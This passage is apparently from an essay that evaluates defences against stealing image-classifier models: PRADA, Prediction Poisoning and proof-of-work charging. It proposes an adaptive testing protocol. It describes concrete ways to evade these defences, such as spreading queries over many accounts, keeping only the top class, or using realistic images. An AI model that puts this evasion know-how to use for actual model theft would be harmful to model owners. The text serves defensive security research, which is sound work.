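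They call these figures a lower bound because they calculated the distances an attacker would need without making pictures that had them. They tried to make such pictures, mostly with random noise, but failed. The bound applies only to this way of evading the detector, and there are easier ones. PRADA checks each customer's queries separately and doesn't run its test until it has more than 100 distances. An attacker could therefore spread those 1,600 queries over 16 accounts, 100 to each, and the detector would never run. Juuti and colleagues acknowledge that enough accounts would defeat PRADA, but their overhead figures don't reflect this.

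A thief can also avoid altered pictures. *D-ADD* (2025) finds PRADA insensitive to attacks such as Knockoff Nets, which sends ordinary photographs. Knockoff Nets was published after the first version of PRADA, so its absence from the original test isn't a fault, but PRADA's claim to detect "all prior model extraction attacks" quickly went out of date.

### Altering the answers

A defender can also return misleading probabilities. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Prediction Poisoning*, start from how a thief trains a substitute. Each answer from the target contributes a gradient, which tells the thief how to adjust the substitute's parameters. The defence chooses false probabilities whose gradient points as far as possible from the true one. If y is the true list of probabilities and ỹ the altered one, it looks for

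max ‖ Gᵀỹ/‖Gᵀỹ‖ − Gᵀy/‖Gᵀy‖ ‖², subject to ‖ỹ − y‖ ≤ ε

where G holds the gradients of the substitute's log-probabilities, one row per class. The defender can't see the thief's substitute, so the defence calculates G on a stand-in network with random parameters.

The perturbation budget here limits the sum of the absolute changes that the defender can make to the probabilities. For example, changing (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) uses 0.4 of the budget. One version of the defence must leave the most probable class unchanged, so that honest customers who need only the class are unaffected. The other version may change the class.

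Orekondy and colleagues tested four attacks with 50,000 queries each on six image classifiers. They compared the stolen model's accuracy with the defended model's, and did not use fidelity as their measure. On handwritten digits, the defence lowered the accuracy of a model stolen with Knockoff Nets from 99.1% to 69.8%, while lowering the defended model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. On photographs of 200 kinds of bird, the stolen model's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 41.9%, and the defended model's fell by two points.

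Some of the other attacks were too weak to test the defence. One produced a substitute with 2.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100 even without a defence, so its failure against the defence is little evidence that the defence works. Knockoff Nets was the strongest attack on all six classifiers, and the evidence for the defence comes mainly from tests against it.

The paper also tests attackers who try to subvert the defence by using other network designs and training methods, sending each picture several times, or keeping only the most probable class from each answer. Keeping only the class worked best. Against the version of the defence that preserves the class, it recovered, in the best case, all of the accuracy that the attack had achieved without a defence. The version that may change the class still lowered the stolen model's accuracy by nine points. These results are for CIFAR-10, where class labels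 alone are almost as useful to a thief as full probabilities. On a dataset of 200 kinds of bird, withholding the probabilities lowered the stolen model's accuracy by up to 23.4 points, so a label-only attack might recover less there.

An invented example shows how much this can change the verdict on a defence:

| Attack | Defence | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Trains on probabilities | None | 88% |
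| Trains on probabilities | Alters them | 60% |
| Keeps only the top class | Alters the probabilities but not the top class | 85% |

A paper that ran only the static attack would report that the defence lowers fidelity by 28 points. The attacker can choose the better method, though, so the right calculation is

benefit = highest fidelity without the defence − highest fidelity with it

where each maximum covers every attack that the threat model allows. Here it is 88 − 85, so the defence is worth three points.

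The static result should also have looked suspicious, because the attack that used the probabilities did worse than the one that used only the class. A similar sanity check applies to evasion, where a white-box attack should not do worse than a black-box one.

Papers that propose attacks also test defences. *Black-Box Dissector* (2021) presents a label-only attack, for attackers who never see probabilities, and tests it against Prediction Poisoning and a defence that gives wrong answers to unfamiliar inputs. *D-DAE* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack built specifically to penetrate defences. A closely related paper, *Augmenting Model Extraction Attacks Against Disruption-Based Defenses*, targets defences that disrupt the model's answers before returning them. Its attack tries to detect the disruption and recover the original answers, instead of keeping only the class. *D-ADD*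 (2025) treats it as a known limitation that changing the answers while preserving the top class offers almost no protection against label-only theft.

### Charging for each answer

*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes a defence that leaves the model's answers unchanged but makes a customer's computer solve a puzzle before receiving each one. The computer must find text that, when added to a string from the server, produces a hash (a fixed-length number computed from the input) beginning with k zeros in binary. This takes 2ᵏ attempts on average, so 10 zeros take about 1,000 attempts and 20 take about a million. The server can check the result with a single calculation.

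The difficulty of the puzzles depends on how much the customer seems to have learned about the model. To estimate this, the defender trains 50 or 250 extra networks on different parts of the training data and has them vote on each query. A query on which they disagree counts as revealing more. The puzzles become exponentially harder as the total information revealed to the customer moves away from what an honest customer would have received after the same number of queries.

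Dziedzic and colleagues report both accuracy and fidelity, along with the time it takes to get the answers. These are some of their results:

| Target and queries | Number of queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, honest customer | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 84 seconds | 98.7% |
| Digits, Knockoff Nets | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 5.9 hours | 99.0% |
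| CIFAR-10, honest customer | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 182 seconds | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10, MixMatch | 8,000 | 132 seconds | 163 seconds | 92.2% |
| CIFAR-10, Knockoff Nets | 30,000 | 8 minutes | 24 hours | 88.7% |
| CIFAR-10, artificial pictures | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 88.0% |

According to the paper's summary, the defence makes attacks take up to 100 times as long. In its reported results, however, Knockoff Nets takes almost 290 times as long on digits, while the attack with artificial pictures takes only about nine times as long on CIFAR-10.

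The defence hardly slows MixMatch, the most effective attack on CIFAR-10. MixMatch trains on the target's answers and on an equal number of pictures without answers. Its pictures come from the same collection as the target's training data, so the voting networks do not detect them as unusual. Dziedzic and colleagues point out that a real attacker may not have such pictures. But an attacker who does have them gets a better copy with MixMatch in under three minutes than with Knockoff Nets in a day.

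Dziedzic and colleagues also designed two adaptive attackers. One chooses queries that seem likely to have a low cost, and the other can see the exact cost that the defender assigns to each query. Neither gained much when querying with pictures like the target's training data, because the costs of such pictures hardly differ. They take this as evidence that an attacker can't exploit the way costs are assigned.

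I find this less reassuring than they do. The adaptive attackers did about as well as an honest customer, but an "honest customer" in these experiments is someone who sends ordinary pictures and trains a substitute model on the answers. On digits, this produces a copy with 98.7% fidelity in 84 seconds, so an attacker has no reason to try to trick the defence.

As with PRADA, a thief can weaken this defence by using several accounts. Suppose, as a simplified example, that an account's final puzzle takes 2ˣ seconds, where x is the excess information that the account has gained. If a thief collects an excess of 10 through one account, the puzzle takes 1,024 seconds. If the thief spreads that excess evenly over ten accounts, the ten final puzzles take only 20 seconds in total. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest setting the puzzle difficulty for each query separately, regardless of who sends it,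 which would remove this advantage, but they left implementing and testing the idea to future work.

### An adaptive protocol for stealing defences

All three papers considered an attacker who knows the defence, but each chose its own test. The 2019 guidelines for evasion offer a starting point for a common one. Most of the items carry over with some changes:

| Guideline for evasion | Counterpart for model stealing |
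|---|---|
| State the attacker's goal, knowledge and perturbation budget | State the goal, the data, the kind of answers, any pre-trained models, the query budget and the number of accounts |
| Assume that the attacker knows the defence | The same, including thresholds and prices; only fresh random numbers and replaceable keys may stay secret |
| Check that the attack works on an undefended model | Report the highest fidelity without the defence, for the same query budget |
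| Attack the whole defence | Include the detector, the altered answers, the charges and any blocking of accounts in one test |
| Design an attack for this defence | Imitate honest queries, keep only the top class, try to reverse the changes, or choose cheap queries |
| Average over a random defence's choices | Repeat queries and average the answers, counting every repeat |
| Success should rise with ε | Fidelity should not fall as the query budget rises |
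| An attacker with more knowledge should do better | Training on probabilities should never do worse than training on classes |
| Success should reach 100% with no limit on ε | No exact counterpart |
| Combine attacks picture by picture | No counterpart |
| Plant an adversarial example and check that the attack finds it | No exact counterpart |
| Report clean accuracy | Report accuracy, false alarms and delays for honest customers |
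| Release the code and the model | The same, plus the honest queries used to set thresholds |

Some of these items demand more of the attacker in model stealing than in evasion. A white-box evasion attacker can average a randomised defence's gradients on their own computer without limit, but a model thief has to send a query for every repeat. If ten repeats are enough to remove the noise, a query budget of 50,000 covers only 5,000 different images, so the tester has to find out whether the attack works better with fewer, cleaner answers or with more, noisier ones.

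Trying to reverse the changes also takes some preparation. The thief can't see the target's original answers but knows the method that alters them. They can apply that method to a model of their own and train a network to recover that model's original answers from the altered ones. A tester can do the same without knowing anything about the target's parameters.

Three practices from evasion testing don't carry over properly to model stealing. The first is combining attacks image by image. Evasion testers can do this because the attacker sends whichever version of the image works, but a thief needs a substitute that can answer new inputs. Suppose substitute A agrees with the target on the first six of ten inputs and substitute B on the last six. Together they cover all ten, but fidelity is not 100%, because the thief doesn't know which substitute to trust on which input. The tester should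 report the fidelity of the better substitute, or build a combined model and measure its fidelity.

An evasion attack with no limit on ε should always succeed, but no number of queries guarantees a perfect copy of a model. A thief with unlimited queries may still have the wrong kind of images or too small a network. Even if the thief also has the target's training data and architecture, a failed attempt at stealing is less conclusive than a failed evasion attack with no limit on ε.

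Planting a solution fails in model stealing for a related reason. If a tester plants an adversarial example inside the perturbation budget, a white-box attacker has all the information needed to find it. In model stealing, a good substitute certainly exists, since a copy of the target would be one, but the defence may have withheld the information the attacker needs to train it. When an attack fails, the tester can't easily tell whether the attack was poor or the information was missing, and only missing information would be a success for the defence.

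The protocol would have changed the reported results of the three defences in different ways. PRADA's results would have changed most with the number of accounts. Extra accounts don't help an attacker against the defence by Orekondy and colleagues, because it alters each answer independently. Their main result for CIFAR-10 would have been the nine-point reduction, their best adaptive result, instead of the larger reductions. Dziedzic and colleagues would have had to report the time for MixMatch as their worst case, at least for attackers with suitable pictures.

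### A young field or a different problem?

One explanation for these gaps is that research on model stealing is younger than research on evasion. Many evasion defences also failed as soon as someone adapted the attack, and the checklist for evaluating them came afterwards. On this view, defences against model stealing need a few years of the same kind of testing. The other explanation is that model stealing is a different problem, and some of the methods used for evasion will never transfer to it.

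Success at model stealing is a matter of degree, but this is a weaker objection to comparing defences than it looks. An evasion attack on a picture either causes an error or doesn't, while a substitute model with 85% fidelity may be worthless to one thief and good enough for another. Robust accuracy is also a percentage, though, and evasion researchers could compare results only after choosing a perturbation budget that corresponds to no real attacker. Researchers on stealing could likewise agree on a budget of 50,000 queries, or report fidelity as a curve over the number of queries. Either choice would be artificial, as is the perturbation budget of ε = 8/255 in evasion research.

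A more serious difference is that an attacker's queries can look exactly like an honest customer's. *MISLEADER* (2025) argues that attackers may now have data as broad and relevant as the target model's training data, which makes telling the two kinds of query apart "unreliable or infeasible". It adds that most existing defences assume this can be done.

Basic probability puts a limit on any detector that sees only the queries. Let d be the largest difference between the probabilities that thieves and honest customers give to any possible set of query sequences. Then

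chance of catching a thief ≤ chance of a false alarm + d

If thieves draw their queries from the same distribution as honest customers, d is zero, and any detector that wrongly flags 1% of honest customers catches at most 1% of thieves. If d is 0.05, any such detector catches at most 6%.

The limit is less severe when the two sources differ a little and the sequences are long. Suppose half of an honest customer's pictures show cats, compared with 55% of a thief's. Nobody could identify the thief from one picture, but a detector that counts cats over 1,000 pictures could catch almost 80% of thieves with a false alarm rate of about 1%. If each account sends only 100 pictures, the same kind of detector catches fewer than 10% of thieves' accounts at the same false alarm rate. The threat model should therefore include the number of queries per account, and a defence that relies on it also needs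 some way to stop people from opening new accounts.

In model stealing, the thief wants the model's correct answers, so a service that gives every honest customer a full and accurate answer gives the same answer to a thief who asks the same question. The service can charge for answers, limit how many each person gets or make them less informative, but all of these measures affect honest customers as well. Evasion has no exact equivalent of this trade-off, because an attacker would gain nothing from a classifier that answered correctly on every permitted picture. Zhao and colleagues write that theory can't yet quantify how far different constraints limit the extraction of a model, so nobody can say in general how good the trade-off could become.

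The harm also depends on what the copy is worth. Suppose a thief would gain $10,000 from a copy that costs $500 to make. A defence that raises the cost tenfold, to $5,000, wouldn't deter this thief, who would still make a profit. It would deter someone to whom the copy is worth $3,000. The owner's loss may be larger than the thief's gain. According to Oliynyk and colleagues, the law currently protects models as trade secrets, and an owner whose model leaks can't legally enforce ownership.

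A fixed fidelity score therefore can't show whether a defence is good enough. Evasion research has a similar problem, since a small ε is a poor measure of what an attack is worth to a phisher, and some researchers there have proposed measuring the attacker's resources instead. But an evasion defence can at least aim to make the attack fail, whereas Dziedzic and colleagues aim only to make stealing take more resources. That may be the most a defence can achieve when a service must keep answering queries.

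I think the field's immaturity explains most of the poor testing, and the difference in kind explains why even good tests will support only modest claims. Researchers can run a label-only attack, simulate a thief with several accounts or give the thief realistic pictures. Orekondy and colleagues ran a label-only attack in 2019. But researchers can't expect a defence to give useful answers to everyone and still stop a patient thief with good data.

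A claim can still be precise enough for others to check. For the puzzle defence, the claim might be that a thief needs 24 hours instead of eight minutes to reach about 89% fidelity, using 30,000 queries from a single account and no pictures like those in CIFAR-10. Another researcher could refute this by finding a faster attack under the same conditions, and a company could decide whether 24 hours is long enough to protect its model.
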